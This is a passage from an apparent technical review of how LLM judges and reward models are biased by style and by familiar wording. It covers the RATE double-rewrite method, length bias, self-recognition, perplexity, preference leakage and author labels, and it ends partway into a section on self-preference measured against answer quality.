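The proof by Reber and colleagues divides a text into three parts. The target style, *w*, is 1 for confident and 0 for plain. Everything that stays the same in a rewrite, such as the topic and the language, is *z*. Everything the rewriter may change without being asked, such as punctuation and phrasing, is *u*.

They then make two assumptions. One is that the score is a sum, in which *u* has a term of its own:

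R = g(w, z) + h(u)

In words, the rewriter's phrasing changes the judge's score by the same amount whatever the tone and topic. Tone and topic may still interact. For example, a judge could reward confidence in a physics answer and penalize it in a letter of condolence, and the method would average the two effects correctly.

The other assumption is that each pass through the rewriter replaces *u* with a fresh draw from the rewriter's own distribution. The draw does not depend on whether the rewriter is adding or removing confidence, or on the text's previous phrasing.

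Now take a plain text whose author's own phrasing is u₀. The confident rewrite has phrasing u₁ and the restored version u₂. The difference between their scores is:

g(1, z) − g(0, z) + h(u₁) − h(u₂)

The first two terms are the style effect. The last two rarely cancel for any one text, since the rewriter won't phrase both versions alike. But u₁ and u₂ come from the same distribution, so the difference between h(u₁) and h(u₂) averages to zero over many texts. With a single rewrite, the leftover is h(u₁) − h(u₀), which doesn't average to zero because u₀ comes from a different writer.

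Reber and colleagues describe the remedy as adding more noise, so the estimate needs a fair number of texts to become stable. Its random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many texts. One of the proof's assumptions is stronger than necessary. The phrasing can differ systematically between the two passes, as long as the judge gives it the same number of points on average.

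Suppose that confidence is truly worth 0.2 points, that the judge adds 0.5 points for its own model's wording, and that all the base texts are plain.

| Who writes and who rewrites | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes, the judge's model rewrites | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.2 |
| The judge's model writes, another model rewrites | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0.2 + 0 − 0 = 0.2 |
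| A person writes, the judge's model rewrites, and the bonus is 0.5 for confident rewrites but 0.3 for plain ones | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.4 |

In the first two rows, the single rewrite gives the wrong answer in the ways already described. The double rewrite gives the right answer in both, and the researcher doesn't need to know the size of the bonus or who wrote the base texts. In the bottom row, the rewriter's phrasing depends on the direction of the rewrite. This breaks the second assumption, so the double rewrite gives an estimate twice the true effect.

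### Tests where the answer is known

Checking an estimate requires a feature whose true effect is known. Reber and colleagues chose the first letter of a film review, which should make practically no difference to a reward model. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite reviews to change the first letter from a vowel to a consonant or the reverse. Since GPT-4o tends to correct typos, a single-rewrite comparison compares a misspelled review that begins with a vowel to a cleaner one that begins with a consonant, which makes the effect of the typos look like an effect of the first letter.

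The paper prints four of the misspelled reviews with their scores from ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024. The last two columns show the results of applying the formulas above to those scores.

| Opening of the review | Original | Rewrite | Restored | Single | Double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Imagine that you aer asked" | 0.064 | 0.096 | 0.095 | −0.032 | −0.001 |
| "Up until the last 20 minutes, I aws" | 0.079 | 0.109 | 0.110 | −0.030 | +0.001 |
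| "I would have enjoyed this moive" | 0.052 | 0.062 | 0.062 | −0.010 | 0.000 |
| "In the tilte I write" | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Four reviews are too few to measure anything, but they show how the cancellation works. On average, an opening vowel appears to lower the score by 0.018 points with the single rewrite and not at all with the double rewrite.

The rewrites are poor. In the second and fourth reviews, the version GPT-4o was supposed to begin with a consonant still begins with a vowel. In the third, it corrected the opening sentence and left the rest of the review misspelled, then did the same when rewriting it back. The leftover typos slightly violate the proof's assumption, because they make the phrasing of the rewrite depend on the phrasing of the original, but they do no harm here because both rewritten versions contain the same ones.

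A larger test measured how a film review's length affected its positivity score from DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier that stood in for the reward model. The classifier is accurate enough that lengthening a review should barely change its score. Reber and colleagues assembled eleven datasets, each with a little over 9,000 reviews, in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated. They ranged from one where half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long to one where all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. As the correlation grew, the naive estimate of length's effect became large, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

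They ran a similar test on 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness and complexity, and used ArmoRM as the judge. As they increased the correlation between helpfulness and complexity, the naive estimate of helpfulness's effect rose. Both kinds of rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant, the double rewrite more so. But nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, and an estimate with a constant error would also stay constant. The test therefore shows that the correlation doesn't distort RATE's estimate, but only the tests with a known answer help show whether that estimate is the right size.

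### Length bias in real reward models

The best-known complaint about reward models is that they favour long answers. Reber and colleagues compared the naive estimate with RATE on three open reward models that scored well on a public benchmark in 2024. For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the apparent length bias was considerably smaller under RATE, which suggests that much of it came from long answers being better in other ways. OffsetBias was built to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including length. By RATE's estimate, it corrected the length bias but started penalizing complexity. ArmoRM had little length bias and did not penalize complexity.

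Rewriting twice instead of once also changed the estimates a lot. The clearest case is the effect of length on ArmoRM's scores for answers from ELI5, a dataset of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers from this dataset with all their scores. Averaged over these eight, the estimated effect of length is 0.019 points with one rewrite and 0.002 with two.

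These eight answers also suggest that the rewriter doesn't simply add a fixed bonus to the score. The four short answers scored 0.025 points higher after GPT-4o had lengthened and re-shortened them, while the four long ones scored 0.009 points lower after it had shortened and re-lengthened them. This is probably because the short answers gained detail and polish, some of which survived the re-shortening, while the long ones lost detail that the rewriter couldn't restore. With only four texts in each group, this could be chance, but a model would be expected to have trouble restoring detail it can no longer see.

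Length bias is smaller than it first appeared, but later work has continued to find it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied RATE's double rewrite to four reward models, which chose the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time, whereas the majority of human raters chose it only 33.7 per cent of the time. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and found that problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persist. The finding that has held up best is therefore that the size of a bias depends heavily on how one measures it.

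A single rewrite can be misleading, as a recent example from peer review shows. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) used two models to rewrite papers in a positive or a negative direction along several rhetorical dimensions, and five models to review the results. Among papers originally rated 1 to 3 overall, the average presentation score rose after rewrites in both directions for evidence and scope. From 2.650, it rose to 2.842 after the positive rewrite for evidence and 2.900 after the negative one. For scope, it rose to 2.871 and 2.925 respectively.

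Opposite changes of rhetoric are unlikely to both improve a paper. As with Gemini 3.5 Flash in the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the reviewers were probably responding to something that every rewrite shared. Regression to the mean is another possible explanation, since some papers get a low rating by bad luck and would tend to do better on a second reading even without a rewrite. Comparing the two rewrites with each other rules out both explanations, and the effect of the positive direction then shrinks to about −0.06 for evidence and −0.05 for scope.

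### Running the method

The second pass is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, using OpenAI's discounted batch service.

Getting usable rewrites takes most of the work. GPT-4o saw each answer without the question it responded to, and when the answer was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often replied to it instead of rewriting it, so the researchers had to add an instruction against this. They also warn that models with safety training tend to avoid making a text less helpful, so someone has to read a sample of the rewrites and adjust the instructions.

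Some texts don't have the feature that the rewrite is meant to change. In one dataset, a neutral question about whether folded clothes should be "always the same size" was labeled negative. Rewriting it to be positive and then negative again produced a question about folding them "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues therefore use only datasets in which the feature is well defined for every text.

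### What a second pass can't remove

Double rewriting cancels the changes that the two rewritten versions share. It cannot cancel a change in content that accompanies the change in style, as when the rewriter turns "less" into "far less" whenever it adds confidence and "far less" back into "less" whenever it removes confidence. Checks for content drift are therefore as necessary with two passes as with one, and they should compare the two rewritten versions with each other, because the judge sees those versions.

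The first rewrite can also remove content that the second fails to restore. In one printed example, a user asks for hits from the early 2000s and the original answer names five songs. Asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o reduced it to "Here are some songs from the 2000s." Asked to make that more helpful, it wrote a friendly introduction to a list but no list. ArmoRM scored the three versions 0.102, 0.059 and 0.068, so the estimated effect of helpfulness is 0.043 points with a single rewrite and 0.009 with a double rewrite. The single-rewrite estimate is surely closer to the truth here, because the final answer isn't helpful in the way the original was.

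The second pass can also overshoot. One film review in the appendix praises the film's craft but complains that the story is "a jumble of subplots". After GPT-4o rewrote the review as negative and then as positive again, the jumble had become "a rich tapestry". Since RATE records sentiment only as positive or negative, it treats a mixed review and a rave as the same style. A researcher studying the effect of mild confidence could therefore measure the effect of extreme confidence instead, so it makes sense to count hedges and boosters in the restored texts as well as in the first rewrites.

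A rewriter's habits may also build up from one pass to the next. Suppose the true effect of confidence is still 0.2, but the judge's bonus for the rewriter's wording is 0.5 after one pass and 0.6 after two. For plain base texts, the confident version has been through one pass and the plain version through two, so the estimate is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.1. For confident base texts, the passes are reversed and the estimate is 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.3. As with single rewrites, these errors cancel if there are equal numbers of plain and confident base texts, so a balanced collection is worth having even though the proof doesn't require one.

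Errors that depend on direction are worse because balancing doesn't help. In the bottom row of the earlier table, the bonus was 0.5 for confident rewrites and 0.3 for plain ones. The estimate is 0.4 for both plain and confident base texts, so the two groups agree and the error doesn't show. A gap between the groups doesn't prove that habits have accumulated, because confidence may really be worth more in one set of texts than in the other.

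The effect of a rewrite probably depends somewhat on whether the rewriter is adding or removing a feature. *RewardExplainer* had GPT-5-mini grade straightforward rewrites on a ten-point scale. Rewrites that added a feature averaged 9.38, and rewrites that removed one averaged 7.97. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the averages were 9.44 and 8.43. A more careful procedure, which guides the rewriter with evidence about the feature, nearly closed the gap, with GPT-5-mini's grades averaging 9.60 for adding and 9.32 for removing. These grades are models' opinions of rewrite quality, so we can't use them to calculate how much a clumsy removal lowers a given judge's score. But they suggest that adding and removing a feature are different tasks for a rewriter, and that better instructions can make them more alike.

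The rewriting instructions can themselves introduce the problem. RATE's instructions for length and sentiment use the same sentence in both directions, swapping only "longer" for "shorter" or "positive" for "negative". Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each direction in most of their tests. They asked GPT-4o to make an answer vague by touching on a wide range of aspects without much detail, and to undo this by picking the most relevant aspect and discussing it in more depth. The restored answer is then narrower and deeper, so it may differ from the original in content as well as in vagueness. For the second pass on list formatting, the appendix has a copy of the instruction for removing flattery, probably because of a mistake in preparing the appendix. If the researchers actually used that instruction, the restored answers would have kept their lists, and the comparison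 would not have tested list formatting.

The remaining assumption, that points for phrasing and points for style simply add together, is harder to check. Suppose confidence adds 0.2 points to a person's prose but only 0.1 to the rewriter's, because the rewriter's prose already sounds fairly confident. The double rewrite gives 0.1, since it compares only texts that the rewriter has written. That figure correctly measures how the judge responds to confidence in model-written text. This may well be what matters for a benchmark that compares chatbots, but it isn't what matters for a judge that reviews papers by people.

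### Judges related to the rewriter

Fein and colleagues report that some reward models are biased towards the styles of particular models, so a judge could favour a rewriter's wording. Rewriting twice should cancel such a bias, because both texts the judge scores then come from the same rewriter. But the experiments on RATE don't establish that it cancels a judge's preference for prose like its own. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o for all the rewriting, and the judges were a sentiment classifier and three open reward models from other developers. The typo test shows only that RATE can cancel the effect of a spelling error.

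Bharadwaj and colleagues came close to testing whether the bonus depends on direction. GPT-4o wrote the base texts, the rewrites and the restored versions, and was also one of three language models that judged the pairs, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If GPT-4o had preferred one of the styles much more strongly than the other two judges did, that might have been a sign that direction matters. But the paper reports the average of the three judges, so readers can't make this comparison from the published figures. Because GPT-4o also wrote the base texts, even a single rewrite would have compared GPT-4o with itself, and the second pass had less to correct than it would with texts by people.

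Related judges are a particular concern because most chatbots have a characteristic level of confidence. If a model usually sounds confident, its confident rewrites will resemble its usual writing more than its hedged ones do, and a judge from the same model may give them a larger bonus. In that case, the double rewrite gives 0.4 instead of 0.2. Off-target changes such as typo correction are less of a concern, since a model is unlikely to correct more typos in a confident rewrite than in a hedged one.

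Newer work doesn't always use a second rewrite. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) combine the scores of a panel of judges and try to reduce the influence of shared biases, such as a liking for long answers. They alter each text in a way that should not affect its quality, record how far each judge's score moves, and give less weight to the patterns of scoring that move most. Some alterations follow fixed rules, such as swapping the order of two answers. Others are rewrites by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also on the panel. The method compares the original with a single rewrite, so if Llama favours its own wording, that preference will be counted as sensitivity to length or formatting.

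This confusion may do little harm for Shin and Sala's purpose, because they want a panel that ignores superficial features, and a judge's preference for its own phrasing is superficial, like a preference for bullet points. Across 12 datasets, their method cut the average error of numerical scores by up to 26.8 per cent compared with the best existing way of combining judges. The confusion matters more if someone reads the shifts as measurements of a particular bias, or if the rewrites alter the content. If a rewrite loses a fact and a judge rightly lowers its score, the judge will look oversensitive, and the method will tend to discount differences that should affect the score. Shin and Sala show that their calibration is accurate only when systematic errors of this kind are small compared with the effect of the superficial features. Scoring a restored version in place of the original would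 remove the part of the error that both passes share, but it would require one more rewrite and one more set of scores per text.

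## How judges recognise and favour familiar text

A judge might give extra points to a rewriter's wording for any of four reasons. It may recognise the text as its own. It may find the wording predictable, and prefer predictable wording whoever wrote it. It may be related to the rewriter and have similar preferences. Or the prompt may identify the rewriter.

The explanations make different predictions when one model writes a text and another restyles it. Suppose GPT-5.5 writes the plain argument about Mill Street and Claude Opus 5 rewrites it to sound confident. The table ignores any real preference for confident writing.

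| Explanation | Predicted bonus |
|---|---|
| Recognition | GPT-5.5 favours the plain version and Opus 5 the confident one, provided each can tell which text is its own. Other judges favour neither. |
| Predictability | Every judge favours the version whose wording it finds easier to predict, even if it has no connection with either writer. |
| Relatedness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 favours the confident version, though probably less than Opus 5 does. A model trained on GPT-5.5's answers favours the plain one. |
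| Labels | A judge favours whichever version the prompt attributes to it, even if the attribution is false. Without labels there is no bonus. |

More than one explanation may be true. For example, text from a related model is probably predictable to the judge, so the judge could favour it both because the models are related and because the wording is predictable.

### Recognition

The claim that judges favour their own text because they recognise it goes back to Panickssery and colleagues in April 2024. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets. To test self-recognition, they showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person, and asked which it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5 per cent of the time, and the other two also beat chance overall. All three were best at telling their own summaries from people's,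 but Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the GPT models.

The researchers then changed this ability by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on a narrow task. After training on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own work over 90 per cent of the time. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as ones about length or readability, showed the same relationship.

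Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. One problem is that fine-tuning can change more than the ability it targets. In both the recognition test and the quality test, the model picks one of two summaries. A model trained to pick its own summary in the recognition test might therefore start picking it in the quality test too. Both scores would then rise, even if recognition played no part in how the model judged quality before training.

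The unrelated tasks don't rule this out. If a model learned from the length task to pick the longer summary whatever the question, its recognition and preference scores would again move together and fall on the same line.

Preference could also affect apparent self-recognition, because a model asked which summary it wrote might choose the one it thinks is better. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Davidson and colleagues found that models given a different set of prompts picked whichever answer seemed best, regardless of who had written it. Panickssery and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had improved the models' summaries, which would have made them easier to pick out. It hadn't, since judges slightly preferred the summaries from before fine-tuning. But this check can't rule out the possibility that a model claims whichever summary it prefers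 as its own.

A better test would change whether a model recognises its own text without training it to answer any question. This may be possible. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that Ackerman and colleagues found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3 8B Instruct that they could adjust to make the model claim or deny having written a text. Adjusting the same pattern while the model grades would show more directly whether identifying a text as its own makes the model score it higher.

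Tests of newer models suggest that unaided recognition is unreliable. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a given text. Most were right less often than the 90 per cent they would have scored by always answering "no", even though they rarely answered "yes". When asked which of the ten had written a text, they did little better than chance.

A bias towards answering "no" may hide some of a model's ability to recognise its own text. In 2024, when GPT-4 was shown summaries one at a time, it denied writing almost all of them, including its own, yet its confidence scores still partly separated its summaries from other writers'. But this bias can't explain why models also failed to name the writers of other models' texts.

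Other studies found stronger evidence that models can recognise their own output. Laine and colleagues found that some models performed clearly above chance, and *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that models recognise and react to their own output after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Ackerman and colleagues likewise found that the assistant version of Llama 3 8B succeeded at recognising its own output, while the raw version did poorly.

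Some of the disagreement may come from where the text appears. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models can sometimes tell whether they intended an output by checking it against internal traces of what they had been about to write. A judge that receives a text in a fresh prompt has no such traces, so recognition is a bigger concern when a model rewrites and judges in the same conversation than when a researcher pastes two texts into a new one.

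### Predictability

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and choosing among the likelier ones. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which may be parts of words.) It can also read a finished text and report how probable each word was. Perplexity turns these probabilities into one number:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word, p₂ to the second, and so on for *n* words. Suppose a model gives the words of "paint costs less" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. If the last word is instead "peanuts", with a probability of 1/1,000, the product is 1/8,000 and the perplexity is 20.

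A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, because the model generates words to which it assigns high probability. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2024) that this explains self-preference. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, and had eight models judge the same pairs.

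GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference. It agreed with people 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5 per cent of the time when they preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues take the difference, 0.52, as the size of the bias, though later researchers have questioned how much of such a gap is favouritism.

They then grouped the pairs by how much the two answers differed in perplexity. Four of the six judges they could test favoured the more predictable answer more than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, most of the judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. On this evidence, a judge favours its own text mainly because that text is predictable.

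Wataoka and colleagues could not get perplexity scores for GPT-4, the most biased judge, which leaves an important gap in the evidence. They added several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favoured predictable answers more than people did. But the dataset contained none of those models' own answers, so they couldn't test whether a model favoured its own answers beyond the effect of predictability.

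No one changed the perplexity of an answer while keeping everything else the same. Predictable answers may differ from surprising ones in length, for instance, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that judges choose longer answers far more often than people do. The comparison with human votes shows that judges and people weigh some property of the answers differently, but it doesn't show that this property is predictability.

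If judges favour text they find predictable, a style test is confounded even when the judge is unrelated to the rewriter. Correcting a typo or replacing an odd phrase with a conventional one makes a text more predictable to nearly any model. A rewrite that does either could gain points from every judge in the study, so using judges from several model families wouldn't expose the problem.

Predictability is also hard to separate from style, because changing the tone changes the words. If confident prose scores higher because it is more predictable to the judge, whoever wrote it, this is a genuine style effect. It is a confound if the rewriter's other phrasing makes the text predictable. With an open judge model, a researcher can calculate the perplexity of both versions and check whether the difference in perplexity accounts for the difference in scores.

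### Relatedness

Developers often train a new model, called a student, on text generated by an existing one. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours students trained on its own output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

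The preference leakage score measures how much better each student does with its related judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60 per cent of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40 per cent when Gemini judges. The average is 50, and 60 is 20 per cent above that. The same calculation for Gemini's student gives 20 per cent, so the score, which is the average of the two results, is 20 per cent.

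With Mistral students, the score was 23.6 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 per cent for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 per cent for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with Qwen students. Li, Sun and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread, but both high-scoring pairs include Gemini, and a single biased judge can produce a high score. If GPT-4o split its choices evenly while Gemini picked its own student 70 per cent of the time, the score would be about 21 per cent. The results could therefore come largely from Gemini. Alternatively, GPT-4o and Llama may judge so similarly that neither prefers its own student to the other's.

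In further tests with GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students, the score was lower when the judge was less closely related to the source of the training data.

| Source of the student's training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge | 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts |
| A close relative in the judge's family | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative in the family | 2.8% |

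A model two steps removed from the judge by training data can thus get a bigger bonus than one trained by the judge's close relative. This makes it harder to choose an unrelated judge, because family names are public but training data usually isn't. The judges read only students' text, so the figures don't show how large the bonus would be for a rewrite by the relative itself.

The judges seem to have favoured their students without recognising them. When asked to identify their students' answers, they were right 30 to 53 per cent of the time, depending on the judge and the format. BERT, a much smaller language model that the researchers trained for the purpose, told the three students apart with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The answers therefore contained clear traces of their source, and the judges may have responded to these traces without being able to identify the source.

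Li, Sun and colleagues also had a third model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite the answers to neutralise particular features before the judges saw them. For GPT-4o and Gemini, neutralising the style cut the score from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent, neutralising the format cut it to 9.8, and changing the wording cut it to 11.2. For Llama and Gemini, the score started at 18.8 per cent and fell no lower than 14.5. In a separate test on pairs with human verdicts, paraphrasing did not reduce GPT-4's bias towards its students. These results suggest that rewriting by an outside model can weaken the preference, but not reliably.

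Models can also be similar without belonging to the same family or sharing training data. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity by whether two models make the same mistakes, after allowing for chance. Two models that each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly would both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of them by chance. If they actually match on 91 per cent, they exceed chance by 9 of a possible 18 points, so their similarity is 0.5. The paper's measure, CAPA, refines this by counting whether the models choose the same wrong answer and with what probability.

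Nine judges marked answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Accuracy explains some of this correlation, since models that resemble an accurate judge tend to be accurate themselves. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, and still statistically significant for every judge. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

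A judge's bias towards answers that share its errors probably has little to do with wording. If the judge and the writer make the same factual error, the judge will mark the false answer as correct however it is phrased. In a style test, both versions should make the same claims, so this advantage should cancel. It returns if the rewriter introduces an error that the judge also makes, because the judge will not detect the change in meaning. A judge from another model family may not help, because Goel and colleagues find that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve.

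### Labels

Recognition produces favouritism only if a judge identifies its own text and then scores it higher for that reason. Researchers can test the second step separately by labelling the text with its author, so that the judge doesn't have to recognise its own text.

In August 2026, Chae, Kim and colleagues ran such a test in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, using material with no model-written wording. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences and repeated the task 30 times. They then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7 per cent of the time, about five times the chance rate.

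Without labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average. Much of this was because some models chose better ingredients. Kimi K2.6, for example, favoured its own selections by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The remaining bonus for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points.

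The labelled test paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored almost equally. The judge saw each selection separately, sometimes described as "your own selection" and sometimes as the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. The self-label raised the score by 0.43 points compared with the other-label, while the true source made a non-significant difference of 0.02.

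All ten judges gave higher scores to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as someone else's. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges scored higher under the self-label and lower under the other-label. Opus 4.7 raised its score by 0.28 under the self-label but hardly changed it under the other-label. GPT-5.5 lowered its score by 0.34 under the other-label and left it about the same under the self-label.

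The effect also appeared in ordinary prose. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote all of them in one style. On a ten-point scale, the self-label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The true author again made no significant difference. The drop in feasibility is odd if the label simply makes judges more generous. Perhaps the judges associate novelty with impracticality, but we can't tell from this experiment.

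Chae and colleagues count the unlabelled result against the predictability explanation, because each judge's own selections should have been familiar to it. This seems too strong, because Wataoka and colleagues measured how predictable a text's wording is, and here the wording came from a fixed list that the researchers shuffled each time. The result shows that judges gave no bonus to their own choices of story ingredients, but not whether they would favour their own phrasing.

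Earlier label experiments had less consistent results. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on pairs of summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preference on one of the two datasets, but the swap had no clear effect on the other dataset or with Llama 2. Real model names complicate these experiments because a judge may have learned a model's reputation from its training data. Chae and colleagues used anonymous labels to avoid this, citing a study by Saraf and colleagues in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them.

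Experiments with author labels suggest that recognising a text's author would bias a judge, but recognition experiments suggest that judges often don't recognise the author unaided. Researchers can easily leave labels out of a style test, but they can also reveal authorship by accident. For example, if a chatbot restyles a text and then compares the two versions in the same conversation, it can see from the earlier messages which version it wrote.

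### Whose fingerprint a rewrite bears

When judges aren't told who wrote a text, any self-preference must come from traces in the text itself. It therefore depends on how much of the base author's style survives a rewrite and how much of the rewriter's style replaces it.

Text that has not been rewritten is easy to trace to the model that produced it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. It identified the source of new answers 97.1 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. Much of the difference between models is in word choice, since classifiers were still right 88.9 per cent of the time with punctuation removed and the words in random order. Formatting elements alone, such as headings, bold type and lists, allowed 73.1 per cent accuracy.

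"Certainly" was one of GPT-4o's most characteristic words, and it is also a standard booster, a word that expresses confidence. A rewriter that adds it to make a text sound confident therefore also makes the text a little more like GPT-4o's writing, whichever model does the rewriting. Because such words mark both the target style and a particular model's writing, the choice of which models do the rewriting cannot completely separate the two.

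Models can also pick up each other's fingerprints through training data, which is a plausible mechanism for preference leakage. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9 per cent of the time. When they trained Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at distinguishing them fell from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

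Studies of rewritten text seem to disagree about whether traces of the base author remain. Sun and colleagues had an outside model, such as GPT-4o mini, rewrite answers from the five chatbots. A classifier could still identify the original chatbot 91.4 per cent of the time after paraphrasing, 91.8 per cent after translation into Chinese and 58.1 per cent after summarising. The rewriting model's style can't explain these results, because it was present in all the rewrites. The classifier must have used something from the original answers, such as their level of detail or the points they made.

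In an earlier experiment, *A Ship of Theseus* (Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2023) found that the rewriter's style replaces the original author's. The texts came from people and six language models, and the paraphrasers included ChatGPT. A classifier that identified each text's author had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, of 0.77 on the original texts. After ChatGPT paraphrased them, the classifier mostly attributed them to ChatGPT. Its score was 57.1 per cent lower when the original author counted as the right answer, but only 6.9 per cent lower when ChatGPT did.

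Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on rewritten text, so it could learn which traces survive, while Tripto and colleagues trained theirs only on originals, so it relied on traces that paraphrasing removes. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) tried both kinds of training on reports of financial risk from seven models. A classifier trained on originals was right 98.7 per cent of the time before rewriting, 53.1 per cent after paraphrasing and 29.0 per cent after a rewrite in the style of company filings. Chance was about 14 per cent. A similar classifier trained on examples of all the rewriting methods scored over 99 per cent.

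A judge in a style test is more like the classifier trained on originals, because it hasn't been trained to trace rewritten text back to its author. It can probably recognise its own model's usual style to some extent, but a thorough rewrite by another model will mostly remove that style. The traces of the base author that survive are likely to be in the content. Both versions share that content, so a preference for those traces should cancel out when the judge compares them.

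However, style rewrites are often less thorough than paraphrases. In the peer-review study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, most sentences in every version were identical to the original, so the rewrites must have kept much of the base author's fingerprint. Some versions also contained about twice as many of the rewriter's sentences as others. If one rewrite changed much more text than another by the same model, comparing the two only partly cancels the rewriter's fingerprint. Reporting the share of altered sentences in each version would show how serious the imbalance is.

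A second rewrite may add much less of the rewriter's style than the first. Tripto and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each text three times in succession. The classifier's score for naming the original author fell from 0.77 to 0.33 after the first pass, then only to 0.31 and 0.29. This is encouraging for RATE, which compares texts that differ by one pass. But ChatGPT received the same request each time. If a rewriter changes a few sentences to add confidence and a different few to remove it, the text might contain much more of the rewriter's wording after the second pass than after the first.

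## Measuring self-preference apart from answer quality

A model that prefers its own answer when acting as a judge may be right. If one model solves 90 per cent of a set of maths problems and another solves half, an impartial judge would usually prefer the first model's answers, and so should the first model when it is the judge. To tell whether a high win rate for its own answers reflects bias, we therefore need to know how often those answers were better.

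### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

The simplest way to separate self-preference from answer quality is to use tasks with an answer key. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven open models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families each judge their own answers against those of the same seven opponents. The tasks were maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice factual questions (MMLU) and short programs checked by tests (MBPP+).

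To separate deserved wins from undeserved ones, they looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. Self-preference is legitimate when the judge picks its own answer and that answer is the correct one. It is harmful when the judge picks its own answer although the other one is correct. This gives two measures:

legitimate share = (own answer picked and correct) / (own answer picked)

harmful rate = (own answer picked and wrong) / (own answer wrong)

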